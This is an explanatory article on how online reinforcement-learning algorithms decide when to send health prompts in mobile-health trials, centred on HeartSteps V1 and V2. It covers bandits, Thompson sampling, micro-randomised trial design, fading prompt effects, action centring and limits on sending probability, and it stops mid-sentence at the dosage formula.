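# Online reinforcement learning in mobile-health trials: how algorithms learn on people when to prompt them

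## What it means for a health app to learn on its users

In some health apps, an algorithm decides when to send a prompt, or which prompt to send, and keeps learning from the people who receive the prompts. This technique is called online reinforcement learning. The algorithm learns which actions bring the most reward while it is acting, so each person's response changes later decisions. Research teams have tried the technique in live trials on walking, oral health and salt intake, among other things.

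HeartSteps, a walking app that works with a Fitbit wristband, can suggest a walk or send nothing. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes how the second version, HeartSteps V2, makes that decision in a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm may choose an action at five *decision times* a day. The user sets these times, roughly two and a half hours apart, to fit the morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and the time after dinner.

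At each decision time, the app records a *state*, a set of measurements of the person's situation: location, steps in the past 30 minutes, yesterday's step total, the temperature, how active the person has been around this hour over the past week, and a running count of recent prompts. The *action* is to send a walking suggestion or to send nothing. The *reward* is the number the algorithm is designed to increase, here the logarithm of the steps in the 30 minutes after the decision. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each state or, in HeartSteps V2, a probability of sending a suggestion. Every night the algorithm uses the day's states, actions and rewards to revise the policy for the next day.

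The reward only approximates what the designers care about. Steps taken in half an hour are a small part of lasting physical activity, and in some trials the reward is even further from the goal. LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that no sensor could detect whether someone had picked a low-salt meal. Their algorithm is therefore designed to raise the chance that the person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a shop or restaurant. Someone who has learned to shop for low-salt food may stop opening the app, which lowers the reward even though the person is doing what the trial intended.

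### Why the algorithm learns during the trial

A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* adapts the timing and content of support to a person's changing circumstances. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* describes the aim as providing the right type and amount of support at the right time. The scoping review *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* covered 62 such interventions, for behaviours from fluid intake to gambling, and 71% of them set out to evaluate feasibility, acceptability or usability. Much of that literature therefore examines whether people can and will use these systems, a step that comes before testing whether the systems improve health.

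The definition does not require an algorithm that learns, and early trials used rules that the designers wrote beforehand. In Sense2Stop, a smoking-cessation study that Gonzalez and colleagues describe, the team decided in advance to send some reminders about stress-reduction exercises when wearable sensors classified the person as stressed, and the rest at other times. Such rules are hard to write because behavioural theory is rarely specific enough to guide individual prompts. In *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), for example, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues wrote that the theories of the time could not settle how soon an app should lower a step goal that someone keeps missing.

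A team could first run an experiment to find out when prompts help, and then write the rules. The analysis would be simpler, but the benefit would go to future patients. Learning during the trial is meant to help the people already enrolled. It also lets the prompting policy differ between people and change when a person's responses change. The case for learning during the trial depends on how much people differ or change, and on whether an algorithm can detect this before the trial ends.

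The second condition is hard to meet. Five decision times a day for 90 days come to 450 decisions per person, or fewer once the app excludes times when it isn't allowed to send anything. LowSalt4Life 2 was expected to have only two to four decision times a week. The rewards are also noisy. A wristband counts some hand movements as steps, and the phone doesn't record the meeting that kept someone at a desk. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's half-hourly step count varies with a standard deviation of 200 steps, and that a suggestion adds 20. After 450 decisions, half with a suggestion and half without, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 19 steps, nearly as large as the effect itself, so one person's data from a whole trial would barely distinguish a useful prompt from a useless one.

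The effect may also change while the algorithm is estimating it. In the first HeartSteps trial, the suggestions became less effective over the weeks. And a person who tires of the app leaves before the algorithm has learned much. Designers have two main ways to learn more from limited data. They can start the algorithm from an earlier trial's results, as Liao and colleagues did, or they can use *pooling*, in which data from several participants shape the policy for each of them. The statistical model in LowSalt4Life 2, for instance, has some parameters for the whole population and others for the individual.

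### Bandits and algorithms that look ahead

Most of these trials use a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks an action from the current context and optimises only the immediate reward. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler with several machines must find out which pays best while paying to play them. *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (Lei, 2017) presents itself as a first attempt to treat tailoring health prompts in real time as a bandit problem. Web companies already used bandits to place advertisements and news articles.

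A bandit algorithm works as if today's prompt had no influence on tomorrow's state. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, write the consequence down in one line: the advantage of sending a prompt in state *s* is the expected reward with the prompt minus the expected reward without it, *r*(*s*, 1) − *r*(*s*, 0). Reinforcement learning that looks ahead compares the two actions by everything that follows from them:

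$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k} \;\Big|\; \text{action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ at decision } t\Big]$$

The sum includes *R*ₜ, the reward after decision *t*, and every later reward. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later rewards count. When γ is 0, only *R*ₜ counts, and the algorithm is a bandit.

The difference matters because a prompt can help now and do harm later. A mid-afternoon suggestion might add 40 steps but lead the person to ignore the evening one, which would have added 60. A bandit would send the afternoon prompt because it counts only the immediate gain. A forward-looking algorithm with a discount factor γ of 0.9 would value the lost evening steps at 0.9 × 60 = 54, giving a net loss of 14, so it would not send the prompt.

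An algorithm that looks ahead needs more data, because it has to estimate the distant consequences of each action. Liao and colleagues point out that discount rates close to 1 often bring high variance and slow learning. A bandit learns faster but may send too many prompts. Only one of the earlier mobile-health studies they reviewed optimised anything beyond the next reward, using a system that planned step goals a week at a time. HeartSteps V2 is a compromise, a bandit with an added penalty for each prompt.

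### Four rules for exploring

An algorithm that always took the action with the best record so far could settle on a mistake. If the first few suggestions happened to fall on rainy afternoons and failed, it would stop sending them and never collect the data that would correct it. *Exploration* means choosing an action that does not currently look best in order to learn its effect. One early weight-loss study in Liao and colleagues' review explored in a separate block, trying three types of support at random at 10 of its 24 decision times and using whichever seemed best at the other 14. The four standard rules mix exploration with choosing the action that looks best throughout the study.

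*Epsilon-greedy* usually takes the action that looks best so far but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the better-looking one is chosen 95% of the time. The algorithm explores at the same rate after three hundred observations as after three, unless the designer lowers ε.

*Softmax*, also known as Boltzmann exploration, gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated reward. A setting called the temperature determines how sharply it rises. If there are two actions and their estimated rewards differ by an amount equal to the temperature, the algorithm picks the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time. It therefore explores more when the estimates are close, but the basic rule ignores how uncertain each estimate is.

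*Upper confidence bound* methods take account of how uncertain each estimate is. They add a bonus to each action's estimate, larger where there are less data, and choose the action with the highest total. This leads them to try actions that have rarely been used but might be good. The same data always produce the same choice. A stress-management app used this rule to choose among ten types of strategy when a user asked for help.

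*Thompson sampling* chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, calculated from the algorithm's current probability distribution over the size of an effect. While this distribution is wide, the algorithm tries both actions often. As data narrow it, the algorithm more consistently chooses the action that appears better.

Random prompting is useful to the scientists as well as to the algorithm. To work out afterwards what a prompt did, they need comparable moments with and without one, and they need to know how likely a prompt was at each moment. Gonzalez and colleagues say this is why Thompson sampling has become the most common approach in digital intervention trials.

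In an example that again uses invented figures, the team expects before the trial that a suggestion will add 20 steps to the next half-hour. It expresses its uncertainty as a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 40. Zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, so 69% of the distribution lies above zero, and the algorithm therefore sends the suggestion with probability 0.69.

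Eleven days later the app has 54 usable decision times on record, 36 with a suggestion and 18 without, and the half-hours with a suggestion came out 70 steps lower on average. With the same standard deviation of 200 steps per half-hour, the standard error of that difference is 200 × √(1/36 + 1/18), or about 58. Bayes' rule weights the old belief and the new estimate by the inverse of their variances:

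$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/40^2 + 1/58^2} \approx 1084, \qquad \text{mean} \approx 1084\left(\frac{20}{40^2} - \frac{70}{58^2}\right) \approx -9$$

The new belief has mean −9 and standard deviation 33. Because 39% of it lies above zero, the chance of sending falls from 69% to 39%. If the half-hours with a suggestion had come out 50 steps higher instead, the chance would have risen to 82%. An algorithm that followed the raw averages would have stopped sending after those eleven days, although chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in nine if suggestions had no effect. In HeartSteps V2 the estimated effect also depends on the state, so one person can have different sending probabilities in different places on the same day.

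### Randomising moments and randomising people

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each participant again at every decision time, often hundreds of times. Klasnja and colleagues proposed it as a way to build just-in-time adaptive interventions. In their example, HeartSteps, five decision times a day over 42 days give 210 randomisations per person for the walking suggestions alone. Analysts compare what people do after a prompt with what they do when no prompt is sent. Much of the comparison is within the same person, so the trial can be small. Klasnja's team calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect a standardised effect of 0.10, small by the usual conventions, even if participants could receive suggestions only half the time.

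Such a trial measures an outcome that follows soon after each decision. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing among experimental designs, gives the example of a smoker who reports the strength of an urge and then has a 50% chance of getting a prompt. The researchers check for lapses over the next three hours and can test at what level of urge a prompt helps most. Because the randomisation is repeated, they can also see whether an effect wears off. The protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* randomises three kinds of reminder at every scheduled mealtime, partly to test this.

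In contrast, a trial that randomises people assigns each participant once to an arm, such as a learning algorithm or a comparison, and compares the arms at the end. According to the review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, randomising people measures the average effect on distant outcomes across a population, while micro-randomisation measures short-term responses at particular moments.

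Randomising prompts and randomising people measure different effects, so neither can replace the other. A suggestion might reliably add steps in the next half-hour but leave the month's total unchanged because the person skips the evening walk. Only a comparison between people who did and did not have the app would reveal that. But a difference between those two groups reveals little about which prompts produced it. If the app mostly sent suggestions on free afternoons, when people would walk more anyway, the suggestions would look more effective than they were, and randomising people at the start would not remove that bias. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) therefore treats micro-randomisation as a way to develop an intervention, with a conventional randomised trial to evaluate it later.

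The choice of comparison arm also affects what a trial can show. If a learning algorithm outperforms an arm without prompts, the prompts alone may explain the difference. DIAMANTE, a text-message trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had a random-message arm as well as a control arm. LowSalt4Life 2 first randomises people to the app with or without prompts. After two months, it randomises those with prompts again, either to continue as before or to switch to a version that learns.

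One trial can do both kinds of randomising. Thompson sampling still decides each prompt by a weighted coin toss, so the learning arm is also micro-randomised, with probabilities that change as the data come in. Analysts can correct for these changes if the app records the probability it used each time and never lets it get too close to 0 or 1.

### What can go wrong for a participant, and the usual protections

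Most of the harm a prompt can do is mundane, such as when a suggestion to take a walk arrives in the middle of a meeting or just after the person has come back from one. Each prompt imposes some *burden*, meaning interruption, effort and annoyance, and repeated prompts bring *habituation*, a weakening of the response. Annoyed participants may ignore or abandon the app and lose whatever benefit it gave them. Exploration adds to these harms by design. In the example above, the algorithm keeps sending suggestions at 39% of decision times even after the evidence favors not sending them. The serious danger is a prompt at an unsafe moment, especially while the person is driving.

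The first protection is to give the algorithm few options. The research team writes or approves the messages beforehand, and the algorithm only chooses among them, so it cannot invent advice even if it learns badly. In HeartSteps V2, it decides only whether to send a suggestion.

*Availability* rules prevent the algorithm from sending prompts at certain moments. HeartSteps does not send a walking suggestion when the phone's activity recognition indicates that the person is driving or already walking, whatever the expected reward. This rule can misfire because the sensor can mistake one activity for another. At all other moments, the probability of sending a prompt has an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit ensures some time without prompts, however well they seem to work, and the lower limit keeps the algorithm from stopping prompts after a week of poor results.

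Trials also go through ethics review. The University of Southern California's review board approved HeartSteps II, a year-long trial in Southern California, in December 2018, and every participant gave informed consent, according to *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*. Consent is less specific here than in a drug trial because nobody can tell participants in advance which policy the algorithm will learn.

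Participants can also pause the prompts. The HeartSteps design that Klasnja and colleagues describe has a snooze button that stops suggestions for two, four, eight or twelve hours. While suggestions are off, the person counts as unavailable, and the team warns that the people who find the app most annoying may drop out of the comparison. The estimated effect of a prompt then increasingly reflects the people who still tolerate the prompts.

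## HeartSteps V1: how the effect of prompts fades

The first HeartSteps trial, HeartSteps V1, had no learning algorithm. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports on six weeks in which an app sent suggestions to 44 adults at random, with fixed probabilities. The trial therefore shows how people's responses to prompts change over time, without changes in an algorithm's behaviour affecting the results.

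### How the app chose what to send

The participants were sedentary adults in Michigan who wore a Jawbone Up activity tracker on the wrist, according to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The study team first planned a decision time for every waking minute. It then cut these to five periods a day, from the morning commute to after dinner, because earlier data on employed people showed that a person's step count varied most then.

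At each decision time when the participant was available, the app drew one of three options. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* gives the probabilities:

- a walking suggestion, which took two to five minutes to carry out: 0.3
- an anti-sedentary suggestion, one or two minutes of movement such as stretching the arms: 0.3
- no suggestion: 0.4

The app tailored the wording of suggestions to the person's location, the weather, the time of day and the day of the week. Otherwise, context only determined whether a participant was available for a suggestion. Participants were unavailable while driving or walking, for 90 seconds after a bout of activity, and whenever they had switched suggestions off. Each evening, a separate random draw determined whether the app sent a prompt to plan the next day's activity.

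The team chose the probabilities with the burden on participants in mind. In pilot testing it aimed for two suggestions a day, but people missed about one a day because they left their phones in bags and coat pockets. The team therefore raised the average to three, expecting participants to see two. That average assumes five usable decision times a day. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025), a re-analysis of the trial, reports that participants were available at about 80% of decision times, which would lower the real average to about 2.4 suggestions a day.

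### Why later papers give 37 participants and a probability of 0.30

The registration record in Veeva's *A Micro Randomized Trial of HeartSteps* lists 44 participants and a 0.6 probability of receiving a message. Liao and colleagues report 37 adults and a probability of 0.30 for the same trial. Their probability covers only walking suggestions, the type of prompt their algorithm was to control. The remaining 0.70 includes both anti-sedentary suggestions and times when no message was sent.

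*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* covers 37 participants, evidently those whose data entered the analysis, and reaches the same main result as the original report on 44. It doesn't explain why the other seven are missing. Some of them may have left because the suggestions annoyed them, which would make the published effects look better than they were.

*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reduces the sample further, to 27, by leaving out users who never interacted with the app. That may suit a study of how engaged users respond, but it makes the data a poor guide to the next trial, which will also enrol people who ignore the app. Gazi and colleagues advise teams to keep disengaged participants in the data when simulating a future trial.

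### The effect in the next half-hour

Across the six weeks and both types of suggestion, sending one raised the step count in the next 30 minutes by an average of 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253 (p = .06). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.6% decrease to a 31% increase, so the data do not quite rule out an average effect of zero.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports that walking suggestions raised step counts by 24%, or 59 steps (p = .02). That p-value implies a confidence interval of very roughly 4% to 48%. Anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect. Step counts are a poor measure of their effect, since a person can stretch without taking a step, but anti-sedentary suggestions interrupted people as often as walking suggestions did.

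These percentages come from a model of the logarithm of the step count, with half a step added to each count because zero has no logarithm. The logarithm keeps a few very long walks from dominating the result but gives great weight to small movements by someone who is sitting still. On this scale, going from no steps to 10 counts as much as going from 100 to about 2,100. The 35 extra steps are best read as 14% of the average half-hour step count, not as a direct count.

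Location may also matter. A walking suggestion raised the step count by about 53% at home or at work, compared with 5% elsewhere. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .049) and came from one of several exploratory comparisons, so a later trial should test it.

### From the first day to the last

The six-week average conceals a steep decline. On the first day, a suggestion of either type raised the step count by 66%, or 167 steps, with a 95% interval from 22% to 126%. For walking suggestions alone the initial gain was 107%, or 271 steps. In a model that lets the effect change along a straight line, the effect of any suggestion on the log step count starts at 0.507 and falls by 0.018 a day (95% interval 0.006 to 0.031, p = .005). The later values follow from those two numbers:

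| Day of the trial | Effect on log steps | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.507 | +66% |
| 8 | 0.381 | +46% |
| 15 | 0.255 | +29% |
| 21 | 0.147 | +16% |
| 29 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 42 | −0.231 | −21% |

The last row is not evidence that suggestions made people walk less by the end, because a straight line has to keep falling after it reaches zero, even if the real effect levels off there. The estimate is also imprecise, since the published standard errors imply an interval of very roughly −40% to +6% for day 42. The trial shows convincingly that the effect shrank, and its results are compatible with no effect in the final two weeks.

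Later analysts have tried to relax the assumption that the effect changes in a straight line. In *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, Yu and Qian (2024) developed a model for the same trial in which the effect can vary both over the weeks and within the half-hour after a decision.

### Habituation, burden or a change in the person

At least three processes could produce this decline. The first is habituation, where people might barely notice a buzz from HeartSteps by the fourth week. The second is burden, where people may notice every suggestion but ignore it, or switch suggestions off, because they find the app too demanding. The third is change unrelated to the prompts, such as fading enthusiasm for a new wristband, worse weather, or a work project that takes up lunch breaks.

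The right remedy depends on why the prompts lost their effect. Fresh messages might revive the response of someone who has habituated to the old ones, but someone who feels burdened needs fewer messages, however well written they are. If a person's circumstances have changed, neither remedy will necessarily work.

Randomisation rules out one simple version of the third explanation. Each day's effect is the difference in walking between half-hours with and without a suggestion from the same period of the trial, so a general fall in walking would lower both and leave the difference unchanged. Walking in the half-hours without a suggestion also seems to have stayed about level. In the model, average log steps after a decision time fell by 0.011 a day, and the fading effect would account for nearly all of that, because suggestions arrived at 60% of available times and 0.6 × 0.018 is 0.011. This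 is only a hint, since *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* warns against interpreting the baseline part of the model unless that part is correct.

The analysts can't rule out that people's responsiveness changed for reasons unrelated to the prompts. Everyone started receiving suggestions on the first day and stayed on the same schedule, so the number of suggestions received rose together with the number of days in the trial. Over six weeks at 80% availability, a participant would receive about 101 suggestions, and chance would move that total by only about six in either direction. With so little random variation between people, the analysts can hardly separate the effect of receiving more suggestions from the effect of being in the trial longer.

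The number of suggestions a person receives varies by chance proportionally much more over a day or two than over longer periods, so analysts can test whether a run of recent suggestions weakens the effect of the next one. Even a clear result would not separate habituation from burden, because each extra suggestion is both another repetition and another interruption. To separate them, a team would have to vary something that HeartSteps V1 held constant. It could send suggestions to some people at a lower rate, start them late for others, or introduce new messages halfway through for a randomly chosen half of participants.

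### What recent dosage adds

Liao and colleagues looked for signs of burden in the HeartSteps V1 data using *dosage*, a running count of recent prompts in which each prompt loses 5% of its weight at every later decision time. When recent dosage was larger, a suggestion appeared to have a smaller immediate effect, and later rewards were also lower. This is what one would expect if prompts wear people out, and it became the main argument for penalizing the next algorithm for each prompt it sent.

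This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect of a single suggestion, which was randomised. A random draw decides whether a suggestion goes out at 3 pm on a given day, and on average it balances everything else about that moment, including mood, workload and the morning's walking. A person's dosage is not itself randomised. It depends partly on how often the person was available, because suggestions were randomised only at those times. Someone who drives a lot, walks a lot or often switches suggestions off accumulates a lower dosage, and may differ in responsiveness for the same reasons.

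Dosage is also confounded with time, because it starts at zero and builds up over the first days, when the effect of suggestions is falling, whatever the cause. On a steady schedule, dosage comes within 3% of its long-run level after two weeks. If the effect kept falling for another four weeks, recent dosage can't explain that part of the decline.

The choice of the 5% discount also adds some doubt. The team tried several discount rates on the same data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. They found a significant relationship when the count discounted past prompts slowly, but reported no effect size or interval for it.

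A stronger test would trace the effects of the randomised suggestions themselves. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* sets up such an analysis, using suggestions and short-term responses from the first five weeks and an outcome measured in the sixth.

### What a fading effect does to a learning algorithm

An algorithm that assumes a constant effect averages over all its past data. If the effect followed the straight line in the table, such an algorithm would estimate a gain of 30% on day 29, the average of the first four weeks, when the real gain had fallen to zero. On the last day it would still estimate a gain of 16%. More data would also narrow the algorithm's uncertainty around an outdated estimate, so Thompson sampling would send suggestions more consistently.

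Updating the estimate faster would fix only part of this. On day 21 the fitted gain is 16%, about 40 steps. Because the gain is still positive, a bandit with an exact estimate of it would send a suggestion at every available decision time, about four a day instead of 2.4. If extra suggestions weaken later ones, sending this many would make the response fade faster.

The effects measured in HeartSteps V1 are *causal excursion effects*, which compare sending a prompt with not sending one at a single moment, for people who have been prompted on the trial's own schedule until then. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* contrasts one prompt every other day with four a day. On the heavier schedule, people may disengage, and one more prompt could have almost no effect. An algorithm that sends prompts more often because they have worked well therefore moves away from the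 conditions in which they worked.

Liao and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation built from the HeartSteps V1 participants. Their algorithm, which accounts for how a suggestion now can reduce later rewards, earned a higher total reward than a Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of the 37 simulated people. The simulation can't show that this delayed effect is real, because they used the same regressions to build the harmful effect of dosage into it. The two algorithms also modelled walking without a suggestion differently, so accounting for the delayed effect may not explain the whole advantage.

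In a second trial, the HeartSteps team used an algorithm meant to send fewer suggestions to a person whose response was weakening. The team conjectured that the effect would then stop decaying. This assumes that the prompts themselves cause much of the decline, which HeartSteps V1 could not establish because its schedule was fixed. If the decline came from changes in people's lives instead, sending fewer prompts would interrupt them less but would not restore the lost steps.

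## The HeartSteps V2 algorithm: limits on exploration and a price on each prompt

HeartSteps V2 runs a Thompson sampling bandit with two additions. Fixed limits keep the chance of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1, and the expected benefit of the next suggestion has to exceed a threshold that depends on recent prompts. Liao and colleagues designed the algorithm to learn separately for each person, from at most 450 decisions.

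### One decision from start to finish

At each decision time, the app first checks whether the person is available. If they are not, for example because the sensors detect that they are driving, the app skips the rest of the procedure and sends no prompt, despite the lower limit on the sending probability. The algorithm also learns nothing from that moment, because sending a prompt was not an option.

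If the person is available, the app collects seven features of the situation. All seven help to predict how much the person will walk without a suggestion. Four of them also help to predict how much a suggestion will add, and Ghosh and colleagues define these as follows:

- dosage, the running count of recent prompts
- engagement, which is 1 if the person viewed more app screens yesterday than on the quietest 40% or so of recent days, and otherwise 0
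- location, which is 0 at home or at work and 1 elsewhere
- variation, which is 1 if the person's step count in this time slot has varied at least as much over the past week as it typically does, and otherwise 0

A linear model combines the features to predict the reward:

$$R_t = g(S_t)^{\top}\alpha + A_t\, f(S_t)^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon_t$$

*R*ₜ is the logarithm of the steps in the next half-hour, and *A*ₜ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if not. The first term is the *baseline*, the walking expected without a suggestion, and uses all seven features in *g*. The second term is the effect of a suggestion and uses the four features in *f*. The last term, ε, is noise. The algorithm must learn the coefficients α and β.

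The algorithm starts from a normal distribution over these coefficients, which the team derived from HeartSteps V1. In the version Ghosh and colleagues give, the expected effect in average circumstances is 0.47 on the log scale, or a 60% increase in steps. This is close to the first-day effect in V1 and far above the six-week average of 14%. But the distribution has a standard deviation of 2.2, so only 58% of it lies above zero and it constrains the algorithm's estimates very little.

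For any given state, the current distribution over β implies a normal distribution over the effect of a suggestion. Thompson sampling then takes the share of that distribution that lies above a threshold η:

$$p = \Pr\big(f(s)^{\top}\beta > \eta(x)\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^{\top} f(s) - \eta(x)}{\sqrt{f(s)^{\top}\Sigma f(s)}}\right)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance matrix of the current distribution over β, *x* is the dosage, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the threshold is zero. The app applies the fixed limits to *p* and then sends a prompt with the resulting probability.

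Every night, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update its coefficients with data from the day's available decision times, then holds them fixed until the next night. It keeps all earlier data, so on day 90 a response from the first week counts as much as one from the day before. In the live trial, some sensor data arrived too late for the nightly update, so the software used imputed values instead.

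### Action centring

In HeartSteps V1, the baseline was about seven times as large as the effect of a suggestion. The V2 model describes this baseline crudely, using seven features and assuming that their influence stays the same throughout the trial. Errors in the modeled baseline can distort the estimated effect if the algorithm sends more suggestions during periods when the person walks more anyway.

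Suppose a participant goes on holiday and then returns to work (the figures here are invented). Without a suggestion, the person would walk 400 steps per half-hour on holiday and 100 back at work. Each period has 100 decision times, and a suggestion adds 20 steps in both. The algorithm sends suggestions with probability 0.8 during the holiday and 0.2 afterwards, so 80 of the 100 suggestions arrive on holiday. Half-hours with a suggestion average 360 steps, and those without one average 160. The raw difference is 200 steps, ten times the true effect. A baseline model without a holiday feature can correct only part of this error.

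*Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) introduced a remedy that HeartSteps V2 adopts. The model replaces the action *A*, which is 0 or 1, with *A* − π, where π is the probability with which the app sent a suggestion at that moment:

$$R_t = b_t + (A_t - \pi_t)\,\beta^{\top} f(S_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *b*ₜ is the reward expected before the app makes its random draw. The model predicts it from the seven features in *g* and from the four features in *f* multiplied by π.

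On holiday, each half-hour with a suggestion now gets a weight of 0.2 and each one without a suggestion gets −0.8. There are 80 half-hours with a suggestion and 20 without, so the weights add up to zero and the 400 steps the person would have walked anyway cancel out. At work, the weights are 0.8 and −0.2, and the ordinary 100 steps cancel in the same way. The weighted sum of steps is 320 in each period. Dividing the total of 640 by the sum of the squared weights, which is 32, gives an effect of 20 steps, the true value.

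In a live trial the cancellation holds only on average, because chance decides how many suggestions the app sends. It works because the team knows the probability of every random draw. Given the state, the draw is unrelated to anything else that affects the person's walking, measured or not. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* shows in theory and in experiments that the performance of a suitably designed algorithm of this kind does not depend on how complex the baseline is.

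A poor baseline model still slows learning, because the variation it fails to explain remains as noise. Centring protects only against errors in the baseline model, so it does not help if the treatment effect fades over the weeks, as it did in V1.

The method also requires the app to randomize. If the app were certain to send a suggestion, *A* − π would always be zero and that decision time would add nothing to the estimate. More generally, a decision time contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8, 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.01.

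### Keeping the probability between 0.1 and 0.8

In the 2019 paper by Liao and colleagues, the algorithm keeps the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.1 and 0.8. If *p* is 0.97, the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.8, and if *p* is 0.02, it sends one with probability 0.1. For a person available at all 450 decision times, the expected number of suggestions is therefore between 45 and 360.

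The limits have two purposes. One is to keep the algorithm learning, so that it can detect a change in a person's response. At the lower limit, a probability of 0.1, the person still receives about one suggestion every two days. The algorithm detects a change slowly at this limit, because it needs almost three times as many decision times as at a probability of 0.5 to learn the same amount.

The second purpose is to let researchers analyse the data after the trial. They often correct for unequal sending probabilities with *importance weights*, which divide each observation by the probability of the action taken. If the app sent a suggestion when the sending probability was at its lower limit of 0.1, that half-hour gets a weight of 10, because it represents ten similar moments, nine of which passed without a suggestion. A moment without a suggestion gets a weight of at most 5 (1/0.2), when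 the sending probability was 0.8, so no weight in HeartSteps V2 can exceed 10. Without limits, a suggestion sent with probability 0.001 would get a weight of 1,000, and one unusual walk could determine the result.

### Whether the limits protect participants

Clipping is partly a safety measure, because it prevents both a permanent flood of prompts and permanent silence. But the lower limit also makes the app keep interrupting people who get nothing from it. Such a person receives at least 45 suggestions on average over the trial, with at least one on 41% of days, even if the algorithm has correctly estimated that they don't help. Those prompts benefit the researchers and future users, but they benefit this person only if the estimate was wrong or stops being true.

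The upper limit takes fairly few steps away from a person who benefits from the suggestions. Someone who gains 20 steps from each suggestion and misses 90 of them because of the limit loses 1,800 steps over 90 days, or 20 steps a day. But the limit does little to protect people from burden. At a probability of 0.8, the app sends an average of four suggestions a day, and sends all five on about one day in three. The HeartSteps V1 team had aimed for people to see two a day.

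A limit on burden would restrict the number of prompts directly, as HeartSteps does for its anti-sedentary messages. These should average 1.5 a day and be spread evenly over the possible times, according to Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*. Meeting both constraints is difficult because nobody knows in the morning how often the person will be sitting still and available. If the app sends many messages before noon, it may have none left for the afternoon, and if it waits, the day may end without any. The number of walking suggestions is not restricted in this way. If they were sent at their upper limit, a participant could receive an average of four a day, plus 1.5 anti-sedentary messages.

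A threshold of zero wastes more prompts than the lower limit does. If suggestions have no effect on a person, the estimated effect falls above or below zero by chance, and *p* is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After clipping, the average sending probability is about 0.49, which amounts to some 220 suggestions over the trial instead of 45. More data do not help, because the estimate and its uncertainty shrink together. Every prompt interrupts someone, so silence is better when a prompt has no effect on the reward, and Thompson sampling favors silence in that case only if the threshold is positive.

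### Setting the limits from statistical power

The figures 0.1 and 0.8 were chosen by judgement. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) proposes a principled alternative based on *statistical power*, the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The trial team decides how much power the later analysis needs and restricts the algorithm just enough to achieve it.

The invented figures from earlier show the idea: an effect of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 200. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, it has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If *n* is the total number of decision times, this requires

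$$n\,\pi(1-\pi) \ge \left(\frac{2.8 \times 200}{20}\right)^2 = 784$$

With 10 participants and 450 decision times each, the sending probability has to stay between about 0.22 and 0.78. With 20 participants, the limits widen to 0.10 and 0.90, and with 40, to 0.05 and 0.95. This rough calculation assumes that all decision times are independent and that the sending probability is always at one of its limits. A real calculation has to allow for repeated measurements on the same person and for differences between people.

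*Power Constrained Bandits* includes wrapper algorithms, which adjust a learning method's choices to meet the power requirement without changing the method itself. In tests based on HeartSteps, they met this requirement and still raised simulated activity considerably, even under several kinds of model error. The limits stay fixed throughout a trial. Limits that adapt as data come in might reduce reward less, but the paper leaves that to future research.

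The cost has a simple upper bound. *Regret* is the reward that an algorithm loses compared with the best possible policy. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) shows that clipping a policy Π to obtain a policy Π′ gives

$$R_{\Pi'}(T) \le R_{\Pi}(p_{\max}T) + (1-p_{\max})\,C_g\,T$$

where *T* is the number of decisions, *p*ₘₐₓ is the highest probability allowed for an action, and *C*g is a constant that bounds the loss from one decision. The second term is the price of the limits. With *p*ₘₐₓ at 0.8 and 450 decisions, the limits override the original policy at no more than 90 of them. This price never disappears in a longer trial, because the limits keep overriding the same share of decisions however much the algorithm has learned. It shrinks only when the team relaxes the limits, as a larger trial can afford to do.

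Power calculations determine how much randomness the analysis needs, but not how many unwanted prompts a participant should have to put up with. Small trials need the tightest limits, which impose the most prompts on people who don't benefit. A team could meet the power requirement by recruiting more people instead of randomising each of them more.

### Dosage and the price of a prompt

HeartSteps V2 deals with burden through dosage. After each decision time, the app updates the count:

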